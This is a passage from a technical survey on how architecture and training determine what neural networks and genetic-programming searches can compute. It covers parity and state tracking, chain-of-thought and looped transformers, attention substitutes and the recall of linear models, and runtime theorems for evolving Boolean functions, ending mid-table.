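These theorems all concern whether suitable weights exist. To see what training finds, Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on strings of 3 to 40 items and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. A network that has learned a general method should also work on the longer strings. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The second task is a sum in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and the third adds brackets to the sum. The sLSTM is a nonlinear recurrent network.

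| Network | Parity | Modular sums | Modular sums with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba, range 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, range −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, range 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, range −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

On parity, the training results closely match the theory. Allowing negative multipliers raised both designs from chance to a perfect score. On modular sums, the wider range helped DeltaNet far more than Mamba, as expected if the task requires rotations and Mamba's matrices are still diagonal. The sLSTM's shortfall, a score of 0.787, must come from training, because such a network can in principle simulate any finite-state machine. Its designers had reported 1.00 on the same task, but Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

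The restriction mattered much less on ordinary text. Language models of up to 1.3 billion weights trained stably with the wider range and predicted held-back text about as well as with the restriction, or slightly worse. DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics, where tracking a changing state is more often useful. A network that cannot solve parity, a two-state problem, can therefore still be competitive as a language model.

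Siems and colleagues found a clear case in which training failed to find a solution that exists. They proved that a two-layer DeltaNet with the wider range can follow all rearrangements of three objects. But when they trained such a network on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested it on up to 512, it did poorly, and good results required three layers. One layer with two reflections per item learned the same task. With the range restricted to 0 to 1, no number of factors was enough to learn even the training lengths.

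Trained networks also needed fewer reflections than the general theorem calls for. Under the theorem, a layer needs three reflections per item to follow four objects, and four to follow the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. In training, two were enough for both tasks, because each group of rearrangements matches the rotations of a solid body in three dimensions, and two reflections can make any such rotation. Siems and colleagues examined the network trained on four objects and found that it had learned this solution. In one part of the network, both β values were close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the mirror directions. Tracking the 60 rearrangements of five objects is an NC¹-complete problem, so the network did in one layer a task that, if the conjecture holds, no transformer of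 fixed depth can do in a single pass.

Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers a network needs to exceed 90% accuracy as sequences get longer, using three tasks with 60 possible states each. A nonlinear recurrent network and the linear one with unrestricted matrices needed only one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on the task based on the 60 rearrangements of five objects, as predicted. But they also did on a second task, which TC⁰ circuits can solve. Either these networks cannot express the solution, because they can solve only some of the problems in TC⁰, or training does not find it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

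Presenting the input differently can also help. When Grazzi and colleagues gave their networks sequences of rearrangements of five objects, with one item per rearrangement, every network failed completely before the sequence reached 30 items. They then spread each rearrangement over four items, which gave the network four updates per rearrangement instead of one. With this change, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range worked well up to about 200 items, or 50 rearrangements.

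### Running the network more than once

Language models usually get more steps by writing. The transformer reads its input, produces a *token* (a word or part of a word), adds it to the input and runs again. Step-by-step written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is an outer loop of this kind. In the ball example, the model could write the whole row after each swap: 32145, then 32541, then 34521. Each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so a few layers are enough to produce it, and the text serves as the memory that the architecture lacks.

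Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of such steps. For an input of n tokens, their results are:

| Reasoning steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
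| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and some harder problems at most |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row is the earlier result about a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with. A linear number of steps is enough to follow the five objects, since the network can write one row per swap.

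The results in the table are proved by simulation in both directions. A transformer with t steps can carry out any t-step computation of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. To simulate the machine, the transformer must look up what it wrote at a particular earlier point, and much of the construction is there to make attention find exactly the right token. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slight generalisation of the usual way of rescaling numbers between layers. They also let the precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. The upper limits in the table hold without the assumptions about attention and rescaling.

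*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers of constant depth and precision can compute everything that circuits of polynomial size can, if they write out intermediate steps. The number of steps may be any fixed power of the input length n, and the weights may differ for each length. Writing T steps raises the number of operations that can depend on one another from the number of layers to T. This can still be impractical, since with n² steps an input of 1,000 tokens would take a million runs of the network.

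A transformer can also loop internally, without writing anything out. A *looped* transformer passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it answers, and a *padded* one receives blank extra tokens that give it more room to work in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that padded transformers whose number of loops grows like (log n)ᵈ solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the version of TC⁰ whose circuit depth may grow at the same rate. With d = 1 this covers all of NC¹, including the five objects. The number of loops also grows slowly, since going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles log n, from about 10 to about 20.

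Precision matters here, as it did for parity. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the TCᵈ result needs precision that grows with the input. At constant precision, the same looped and padded transformers match ACᵈ, a class whose circuits have no threshold gates. AC¹ still contains NC¹, so a logarithmic number of loops is enough for the five objects even at constant precision.

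Whether looping or writing is more powerful depends on how many iterations each is allowed. Under standard conjectures, a polynomial number of written steps is more powerful than (log n)ᵈ loops, though the steps have to happen one after another. But *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can do every deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic. A loop updates every position at once, whereas a written step adds one token.

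None of these changes alters the list of layers. The same transformer architecture can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it must answer immediately, but with suitable weights it can solve every polynomial-time problem if it may write enough intermediate steps first. As with the loop-free programs of genetic programming, the limit depends on both the network and how it is run, including the precision of its numbers and the number of passes. Capping the number of passes would restrict what a transformer can compute. With at most a logarithmic number of written steps, it can solve only problems that need at most logarithmic memory, whatever its weights are.

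## What training adds to a fixed design

A designer chooses a network's architecture, but training determines which algorithm the network runs. The one-number recurrent network from the parity example can compute parity or count the ones, depending on its weights. A network may therefore learn to reproduce a mechanism that the designer left out. Researchers have examined this most closely for the attention mechanism.

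### Attention without an attention layer

An attention layer works like a lookup table. Three matrices turn each input item into a *key*, which labels it, a *value*, which is the content it contributes, and a *query*, which describes what to look up. In transformers, the layer compares the current query with every earlier key and returns an average of the values, weighted towards the items whose keys match best. A function called softmax turns the match scores into these weights.

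*Linear attention* leaves out the softmax, so it can replace the stored items with a running sum M:

M(t) = M(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ, and the output is M(t)q(t).

If the values are single numbers and the input pairs the key (1, 0) with 5 and the key (0, 1) with 8, the sum is M = (5, 8). The query (0, 1) returns 5 × 0 + 8 × 1 = 8, the value stored under that key.

Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, asked whether a recurrent network with no attention layer could do the same. Their network has memory cells and gates. At each step, a cell multiplies its old content by a fixed number λ and adds something new. A gate multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. These parts are enough to reproduce linear attention exactly:

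1. The input gate multiplies parts of the key by parts of the value, which gives every entry of v(t)k(t)ᵀ.
2. Cells with λ = 1 never forget, so they add up these products and hold M.
3. Cells with λ = 0 keep nothing from the previous step, so they hold the current query.
4. The output gate multiplies the cells that hold M by the cells that hold the query, and a final layer adds the products.

In the example, two cells hold 5 and 8, and two others hold 0 and 1. The output gate produces 0 and 8, which add up to 8.

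To see whether training finds this solution, Zucchet and colleagues trained a gated network with 100 cells to imitate a linear attention layer with random weights and four-number inputs. After training, they could delete 86 of the cells without changing what the network computed. Ten of the remaining cells had λ = 1 and four had λ = 0. The construction needs at least these 14 cells. A suitable choice of keys and queries makes the 16-entry matrix M symmetric, so ten cells can hold it, and the query takes another four.

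In a second experiment, the gated network was trained on a prediction task instead of being trained to match attention. Each prompt contained 12 input-output pairs that followed a random linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. The best that one layer of linear attention can do on this task is a single step of gradient descent on the 12 pairs. The gated network reached an error of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for that algorithm, and the main coefficients of the function it had learned were within 1% of the algorithm's. Its weights were fixed after training, so it was carrying out a step of learning inside its memory cells.

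Zucchet and colleagues also tested the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent design that dominated language modelling before the transformer. One LSTM layer can express linear attention, but training did not find that solution, and the LSTM imitated attention about as poorly as the GRU, a simpler relative that cannot express it. Yet the GRU did best of all the networks on the regression task, presumably with some other algorithm, so a network can do well at a task without being given or learning the mechanism a designer would have wanted for it.

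The substitute also needs far more weights than linear attention. For inputs of d numbers, linear attention needs 3d² weights and the gated construction needs on the order of d⁴, so at d = 100 the counts are 30,000 and roughly 100 million. Training can find smaller versions of the construction when the attention matrices have a simple structure, as they did in the regression task, but Zucchet and colleagues leave open whether attention in real models is that simple.

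*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) later found a related overlap in pretrained language models. It describes how transformers retrieve information from the prompt in two steps. One part of the network condenses each segment of the prompt, such as each answer to a multiple-choice question, into a single token, and a later part picks out the relevant segment. State-space models, the family that includes S4 and Mamba, learned the same two steps without attention, though in a smoother, less clear-cut form.

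### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model given a few worked examples in its prompt can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. This ability, *in-context learning*, became widely known through GPT-3, a transformer, and many researchers linked it to attention. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested this link by training 13 architectures from scratch on small artificial tasks. In one task, associative recall, the prompt lists random pairs such as a 1, b 3, c 2, and the model must then give the partner of b. They trained each architecture at least 243 times, varying the task, its difficulty, the learning rate, the number of layers and the random seed.

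All 13 architectures learned the easy versions, but their scores differed on the hard ones. The scores below are for associative recall with 40 symbols after 31 examples. A perfect score is impossible because some questions are about a symbol that the prompt has not yet shown.

| Architecture | Kind | Best run | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Transformer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mamba | State-space model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
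| RWKV | Recurrent, related to linear attention | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | Older recurrent network | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| DynamicConv | Convolutional network | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Elman network | Simplest recurrent network | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The LSTM's best run came close to the transformer's, but on average it mostly failed. Someone who had trained only one LSTM would probably have concluded that the architecture could not do the task. Inputs with far more examples than in training also hurt the strong designs. With 1,023 examples, Llama 2's average fell to 0.03 and Mamba's to 0.17.

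The training data mattered as much as the architecture. Lee and colleagues gave networks a handwritten-character task that could be solved either by memorising each character's label or by reading it from the prompt. No architecture learned to use the examples in the prompt when they rarely included the character in question. When the data favoured reading the prompt, every architecture except one convolutional network learned to do so in at least one run, but RetNet, among the best on the other tasks, did so in only 2 of 108 runs.

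Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, went further and removed every part designed for sequences. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain stack of layers that takes the whole prompt as one list of numbers. Given enough compute, MLPs came close to the best possible error on in-context regression, as transformers did, and with less compute they were only modestly worse. But the plain MLP failed completely once the prompt held more than 26 examples. The MLP-Mixer, which uses the same kind of layer with a different composition rule, alternating between mixing across examples and mixing within them, did not fail on these longer prompts.

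Tong and Pehlevan also varied how many different linear rules the training data contained. Both MLPs and transformers memorised the rules when there were few, but switched to working out the rule from the prompt as the number grew. Transformers switched at a somewhat smaller number of rules. The training data thus determined which of the two algorithms each architecture learned.

These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they show that in-context learning does not require attention, but not that the alternatives are equally good. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, worked out where each design has the advantage. Their task is a form of in-context regression in which the network may also have to find the right earlier input. When that input is always a fixed number of steps back, a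 state-space model needs less memory than attention to reach the same accuracy. When the network must find the input by its content, softmax attention has the advantage because it can select among the items it has kept. The state-space models they analysed must hold each candidate separately in memory, and need exponentially greater width to match it. Experiments with Llama-type transformers and Mamba-2 agreed with the theory.

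### Recall from a fixed-size memory

Substitutes for attention do worst at finding something by its content, partly because their memory has a fixed size. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states. If the input can be any string of more than b bits, at least two strings must leave the memory in the same state, and a network asked to repeat its input will give the same output for both. Training cannot prevent this. A transformer avoids the limit by keeping every token, but its memory grows with the input.

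Errors can begin well before the memory is full. In the lookup example, suppose a third pair is added with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 2. The sum becomes (6.2, 9.6), and the query (0, 1) now returns 9.6 instead of 8. With two numbers per key, only two keys can be at right angles to each other, so any further key interferes with the values already stored.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the effect in 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each trained on one or two trillion tokens. The models without attention were Mamba2 and improved versions of two linear designs, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. On 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the 8-billion-weight Gated DeltaNet averaged 68.0 and the ordinary transformer 66.9, so these scores show no disadvantage from leaving out attention.

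The recall test gave the models five sentences, each stating a person's birth year, and asked for the first person's year. With nothing else in the prompt, every model scored at least 99%. Allen-Zhu then scattered unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences. With 500 tokens of added text, transformers of every size still scored at least 99.5%, while the 8-billion-weight linear models scored between 94.9% and 98.2% and one of the smallest linear models scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, both transformers at the largest size scored above 97%, while the best linear model of that size scored 68.2%, falling to 50.2% with 4,000 tokens.

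Five names and years take up very little room, so the memory was large enough to hold them. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the question comes last, so a linear model must learn to protect those facts while other text passes through its memory, before it knows which of them it will need. Linear models improved with size, and Allen-Zhu does not rule out that much longer training or better data would close the gap at these lengths. Linear models also scored almost perfectly on a popular test that hides a conspicuous artificial sentence in a long text, so a capability test can easily miss this weakness.

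Having attention does not guarantee the skill either. At 4,000 tokens, the smallest ordinary transformer scored only 39.8%, while a version with small added layers that mix each token with the three before it scored 93.1%.

Adding a few full-attention layers to a linear model restores most of its ability to find information in long prompts. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models that combined six kinds of linear layer with different shares of full attention. In the models with 1.3 billion weights, the share of attention barely affected scores on general language tests. On RULER, which tests finding and tracing information in long prompts, purely linear models scored about 0.1 to 0.35 and a transformer scored about 0.42. With one attention layer for every three linear ones, most hybrids matched the transformer or came close.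 The choice of linear layer still mattered, because RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, stayed near zero even with attention layers added.

Hybrids can also beat the pure transformer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a model with 7 billion weights in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet. The model matched its transformer counterpart, Olmo 3, on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and scored 14.1% higher on RULER with 64,000-token prompts. In *Every Attention Matters* (2025), fitted curves show hybrids reaching a lower training error than pure softmax attention for the same compute. Several companies now release hybrids. According to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Qwen3.5 4B has three linear layers for each attention layer, and Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine.

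*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in a hybrid, the linear layers first re-encode the tokens and then compute the query that the attention layers use to search. A rule that only reduced the number of attention layers would therefore do little to limit recall, but a complete ban would limit it, at least with the training methods and budgets tested so far.

### What a missing primitive costs in compute

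If a substitute exists but is less efficient, leaving out a primitive increases the computation needed for a capability. Researchers express this difference as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 10 means the better method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same error.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. They trained small models of both kinds, with at most 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the results:

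error above the minimum = A × Cᵅ,

where C is the computation used in training. The exponent α was −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but under these fits a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much computation to halve its error above the minimum, and an LSTM needs about 30,000 times as much.

Because the exponents differ, the extra compute needed without the transformer depends on scale. In the experiments it was a factor of 7.9 at a high error and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from the LSTM to an early style of transformer. All the improvements they count up to 2023 multiply to a factor of 3,360, and this switch accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes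 they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding position, each gained less than a factor of two.

The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation from small models. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total of 3,360 changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. With the curves fixed to their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Transformers have had years of tuning at large scale, while hardly anyone has studied how to scale up LSTMs.

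The LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had a single layer and followed practice from before the transformer, so their estimate measures the disadvantage of returning to an old design rather than of doing without attention today. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, reaches a lower training error than a transformer for the same computation. Allen-Zhu's linear models matched transformers on standard tests after the same number of training tokens. On those measures, the disadvantage of omitting attention may have largely disappeared. However, training error is a poor measure of recall, and the sequences in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were only 128 tokens long, so their estimate would miss most of what attention contributes in long prompts.

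How much a missing part matters also depends on the rest of the design. The separately measured gains between the LSTM and a modern transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the overall gain measured at the same error was a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing a primitive by removing it from a design built around it can therefore overstate how much a designer would lose by starting without it.

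Allen-Zhu found a case where a small addition made up for a missing mechanism. Gated DeltaNet has a rule for correcting what its memory already holds, which gated linear attention lacks, and it scored up to 1.1 points higher on the standard tests. Adding the small layers that mix neighbouring tokens, which account for less than 0.2% of the weights, reduced the difference to 0.3 points or less, and the two models' training curves almost coincided. Apparently, much of the correction rule's benefit had come from access to the last few tokens.

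If better algorithms help more at larger scales, restricting primitives holds back large developers more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which automated researchers discover much better algorithms but gain little from them until they have the computation to use them.

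Scale also affects whether a primitive's advantage can be detected. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work with models of 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, a typical size for academic research, most differences between carefully tuned architectures were too small to distinguish from noise. They became measurable at a trillion tokens, where a single run of the largest model costs about $100,000. An automated search that scores thousands of candidates has to use much smaller runs, so it may discard a primitive whose advantage would appear only at larger scale.

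## Which expressible programs a search can find

A search is more likely to find a design that its primitives can express if that design is common among the candidates and if the scores of worse candidates guide the search towards it. The choice of primitives affects both factors.

### How common each function is among random programs

Suppose that programs may use only XOR, and that each program joins a random series of the inputs x, y and z. Repeated inputs cancel in pairs, because x XOR x is always false, so a program computes the parity of all three only if each appears an odd number of times. A series of even length never meets this condition. Among series of odd length, the share that meet it is 22.2% for length three, 24.7% for length five and 24.97% for length seven, and it approaches 25% as length increases. The number of programs that compute parity keeps growing with length because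 there are more programs in total, but a random series of 1,001 inputs is hardly more likely to compute it than a series of seven.

In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) found the same levelling-off with a richer list of building blocks (AND, OR, NAND and NOR). They tested every three-input program of up to 13 symbols, and ten million random programs at each greater length they studied. A program needs some minimum length to compute each of the 256 possible functions. Soon after that length, the share of programs that compute the function levelled off, at a value that differed greatly from one function to another.

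Adding XOR to the list made the two parity functions much more common and reduced the differences between functions. It didn't change which functions programs could express, because the original list contained NAND and was therefore already functionally complete.

The effect was larger with six inputs, where a program can get from 0 to 64 rows of the truth table right. Without XOR, about 90% of programs got exactly 32 rows of the parity function right, and none in the sample got more than 37. The standard deviation of the number of correct rows was 0.34, whereas it would be 4 if all functions were equally common. With XOR, it rose to 0.92, and programs that computed parity perfectly became common enough to appear in the sample.

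Operations that discard information favour simple functions. When AND returns false, for example, the result doesn't reveal which input was false. A program that keeps overwriting a small memory using such operations gradually loses information about its input, until its output no longer depends on it. *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* finds that almost all sufficiently long programs of this kind compute constants. It estimates that for a machine with eight bits of memory, all holding the input, about 3,300 random instructions are enough for 90% of programs to compute constants.

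Reversible gates, which never discard information, produce a different limit. Langdon (2018) shows in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* that scores approach the distribution of heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of a perfect solution is exponentially small but not zero, and solutions that are good enough are more common.

### How few random programs halt

A list of building blocks that includes jumps can make a language Turing complete, but many of its programs run forever. Langdon and Poli (2005), in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes*, studied T7, a minimal Turing-complete machine with seven instructions: an addition, two kinds of jump and four ways of copying data. The fraction of random programs that halt falls towards zero as programs get longer. According to *GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter of the field guide by Poli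 and colleagues, a program of L instructions halts with a probability of order 1/√L, and the programs that halt execute about √L instructions. Ignoring constant factors, about one in a hundred programs of 10,000 instructions halts, after executing about a hundred instructions.

A rough argument explains both numbers. A program that keeps jumping to random positions will probably return to an earlier position after about √L jumps, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. Returning often starts an endless loop, so to halt, the program must reach its end first. It has about √L jumps in which to hit one position out of L, so its chance of halting is about 1/√L.

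Removing the jumps would reduce what programs can express, but it would also make every program halt, so the search would no longer waste compute on programs that run forever. A time limit on each run avoids most of that waste without removing any building blocks.

These shares describe random sampling, and evolution can do better. According to Langdon and Poli (1998), Koza tested genetic programming on all 256 three-input functions, and it beat random search on all but a few of the simplest, which both methods solved easily.

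### What the runtime theorems prove

For some targets, mathematicians can calculate how long evolution takes. They usually study a simplified form of genetic programming that keeps one program at a time. At each step, it inserts, deletes or replaces a randomly chosen part, and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018) surveys the results.

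In the simplest case, AND is the only operation and the target is the AND of all *n* inputs. A program that contains *a* of the inputs gives the wrong answer on 2ⁿ⁻ᵃ − 1 rows of the truth table. When *n* is 3, programs with one, two and three inputs make 3, 1 and 0 errors. Each new input improves the score, so the search only has to keep adding inputs until the program contains them all.

One step in three is an insertion. If the program has i of the n inputs, an insertion adds a missing one with probability (n − i)/n, so the chance of progress at each step is (n − i)/3n. Adding up the waiting times gives about 86 steps for ten inputs. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) reports a measured average of 83 over 30 runs. Mambrini and Oliveto proved in 2016 that the expected time grows in proportion to n log n.

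A longer list of primitives can make the same target much harder to find. If the designer also allows negated inputs such as NOT x, a program may contain both x and NOT x, which makes it always false. Such a program is wrong only on the row where every input is true, which with 20 inputs is one row in 1,048,576. Almost any small change to it leaves the score the same or makes it worse, so the search has little guidance. Mambrini and Oliveto proved that the search almost certainly fails to find the exact solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. Lissovoi and Oliveto extended the result to searches that can make several changes at once.

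Changing the evaluator solves the problem. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe a set of 2n + 1 test rows that restores the n log n time even with negated inputs. In n of the rows, exactly one input is false, and in the other n + 1, every input is true. A program with a negated input is wrong on all n + 1 of the all-true rows, so it scores worse than any program without one. But a person must already know a good deal about the target to choose these rows. Random test rows also allow an accurate solution in polynomial time. This is a weak result, because the always-false program is already accurate on nearly every row.

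Adding OR does less harm. *Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) proves that the search still finds the AND of n inputs in time at most on the order of ℓn log² n, where ℓ is a limit on program size. This result requires letting a single mutation delete a whole branch. Without that change, the search can get permanently stuck at a program of maximum size where every permitted mutation lowers the score. *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023) extends the result to functionally complete lists, with an arbitrarily small error instead of an exact solution.

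The search takes more than polynomial expected time to find parity, even when XOR, seemingly the most helpful choice, is the only operation allowed. Every wrong program is right on exactly half the truth-table rows, so all wrong programs have the same score and the search accepts every change between them. As a program gets closer to parity, random changes become more likely to undo progress than to add to it. For example, if 45 of 50 inputs appear an odd number of times, as parity requires, inserting a random input has a 90% chance of spoiling one of those 45 and only a 10% chance of repairing one of the other five.

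| Operations and inputs | Target | Rows used for scoring | Time to an exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND of n inputs | All 2ⁿ | Proportional to n log n |
| AND, OR | AND of n inputs | All 2ⁿ | At most of the order of ℓn log² n |
| AND, with negated inputs | AND of n inputs | All 2ⁿ | Almost certainly more than polynomial |
| AND, with negated inputs | AND of n inputs | 2n + 1 chosen rows | At most of the order of n log n |
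| XOR | Parity of n inputs | All 2ⁿ | Almost certainly more than 2^(cn/log n), for some constant c > 0 |

Dang and colleagues proved similar results for Cartesian genetic programming, which represents a program as a row of D gates. Each gate can take its inputs from any earlier gate, and some gates may not be connected to the output. The search finds the AND of n inputs in O(nD⁴) time if it accepts equally good mutants, and in O(nD⁵) time if it accepts only better ones. Finding parity takes exponential time when the program has few spare gates.

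Their experiments also show that a search can succeed more often when the genotype has room for more gates than the solution needs. In a test with eight inputs, AND was the only operation, and eight gates were enough to express the solution. When the search accepted only improvements, programs with eight gates reached the target within a million steps in only 17 of 30 runs. With 24 gates, all 30 runs succeeded, half of them within about 144 steps.

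### How the representation affects mutations

The successful searches share a property that Lee Altenberg named evolvability in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (1994). He defined it as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any that exist so far. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* states more exactly that an evolutionary search can beat random search only if the fitness of parents correlates with the upper tail of their offspring's fitness, meaning how good the best offspring are. Building ANDs satisfies this condition because a parent with more of the inputs is a better starting point. With only XOR, all wrong parents have equal fitness, so their fitness cannot predict which of them will have better offspring.

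Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argue that the mapping from genotype to phenotype determines how often mutations help. They compare two attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959, Friedberg found that mutating program code directly effectively randomised what the programs did, so selection could not accumulate improvements. Koza later succeeded by swapping whole branches of program trees. Wagner and Altenberg attribute the difference to how each system represented programs and how variation acted on them.

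Wagner and Altenberg's biological example is the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. When researchers activated it in the wrong places, flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, complete with cornea, pigment and light-sensitive cells. One change thus produced a whole eye in a new place. Wagner and Altenberg call a mapping from genes to traits modular when mutations mostly affect parts that serve the same function and rarely disturb others. They expect modularity to improve evolvability, since evolution can improve one function without damaging another, but they consider the models of how modularity arose too uncertain to judge.

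The mapping may change during a search. Altenberg's model predicts that blocks of code that tend to help wherever they are inserted will spread within programs, as an unplanned effect of selection. If so, later mutations work with more pieces than the list of primitives at the start of a run includes.

A search can reach some targets with one kind of mutation that it cannot reach with ordinary ones. In *geometric semantic* genetic programming, as Lissovoi and Oliveto describe it, a mutation keeps the old program intact and overrides its output on certain inputs. If M is true only for those inputs, the new program is either "old program OR M", which makes the output true there, or "old program AND NOT M", which makes it false. The search can therefore correct errors separately and reach every Boolean function, including parity, by steady improvement.

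The path can still be impractically long. Correcting one row at a time takes on the order of n2ⁿ steps to complete a full truth table. A faster version changes whole blocks of rows and is very likely to fit a modest random sample of any function in polynomial time. But each block depends on only a few chosen inputs, so if the search starts from a constant, the final program ignores all the other inputs. Any program that ignores even one input is right on exactly half the rows of the full parity function, so the search can fit its sample without learning parity.

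### Valiant's model

Each of these theorems concerns one kind of program and one kind of mutation. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model for the broader question of whether some combination of representation and mutation scheme would let a class of functions evolve. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) describes the model as follows.

1. **Target and representation.** The target f is an ideal function that gives the best response, −1 or 1, to every input. The representation is a set of programs that a computer can evaluate quickly.
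2. **Mutation neighbourhood.** Each program r has a limited set of possible mutants. Their number is at most polynomial in n, the number of inputs, and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. None of the mutants may be extremely improbable.
3. **Performance.** The performance of r is the average of f(x)r(x) over inputs x drawn from some distribution. It equals 1 − 2 × (error rate), so a perfect program scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. The algorithm estimates it from a polynomial number of samples.
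4. **Selection.** A mutant is beneficial if its estimate beats the current program's by a set tolerance, and neutral if the two differ by less than that. The algorithm picks a beneficial mutant at random if there is one, and otherwise a neutral one, which may be the unchanged program.
5. **Success.** A class of targets is evolvable if, for every target in the class and from any starting program, the process reaches a performance of at least 1 − ε in a polynomial number of generations, with probability at least 1 − ε.

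The limit to polynomial resources rules out exhaustive search. For n = 100 inputs, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Valiant proved that ANDs of unnegated inputs are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely, and that parity functions are not.

Vitaly Feldman found in 2008 that evolvability coincides with learning from *correlational statistical queries*. In a statistical query, as *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines it, a learner asks for the average value of a function of an input and its correct label, and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. In a correlational query, the learner chooses a function G with values between −1 and 1 and may ask only for the average of G(x)f(x), where f(x) is the correct label for input x, so it never sees an individual input with its label.

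*Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states Feldman's equivalence as two theorems. If a class is evolvable, it is learnable from correlational statistical queries. This direction is easy because measuring a program's performance is such a query, with the program itself as G. Conversely, if a class is learnable from these queries, some evolutionary algorithm can evolve it. Feldman proved this by constructing mutations whose success or failure reveals the answers the learner would have received.

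If a class is not learnable in this way, the equivalence implies that no representation or mutation scheme will work, so adding primitives cannot help. A positive result is weaker because it guarantees only that a suitable representation exists. Angelino and Kanade (2013), in *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, point out that Feldman's construction can pass through arbitrarily complex circuits before reaching a simple target. A short list of primitives or a limit on program size might exclude those intermediate circuits even when it permits the final solution.

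### Why parity gives no gradient

A three-bit parity function shows the problem. When each input is −1 or 1, a parity function is the product of some of the inputs. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and the current program computes x₁x₂, so it is missing only one input.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Target x₁x₂x₃ | Program x₁x₂ | Target × program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
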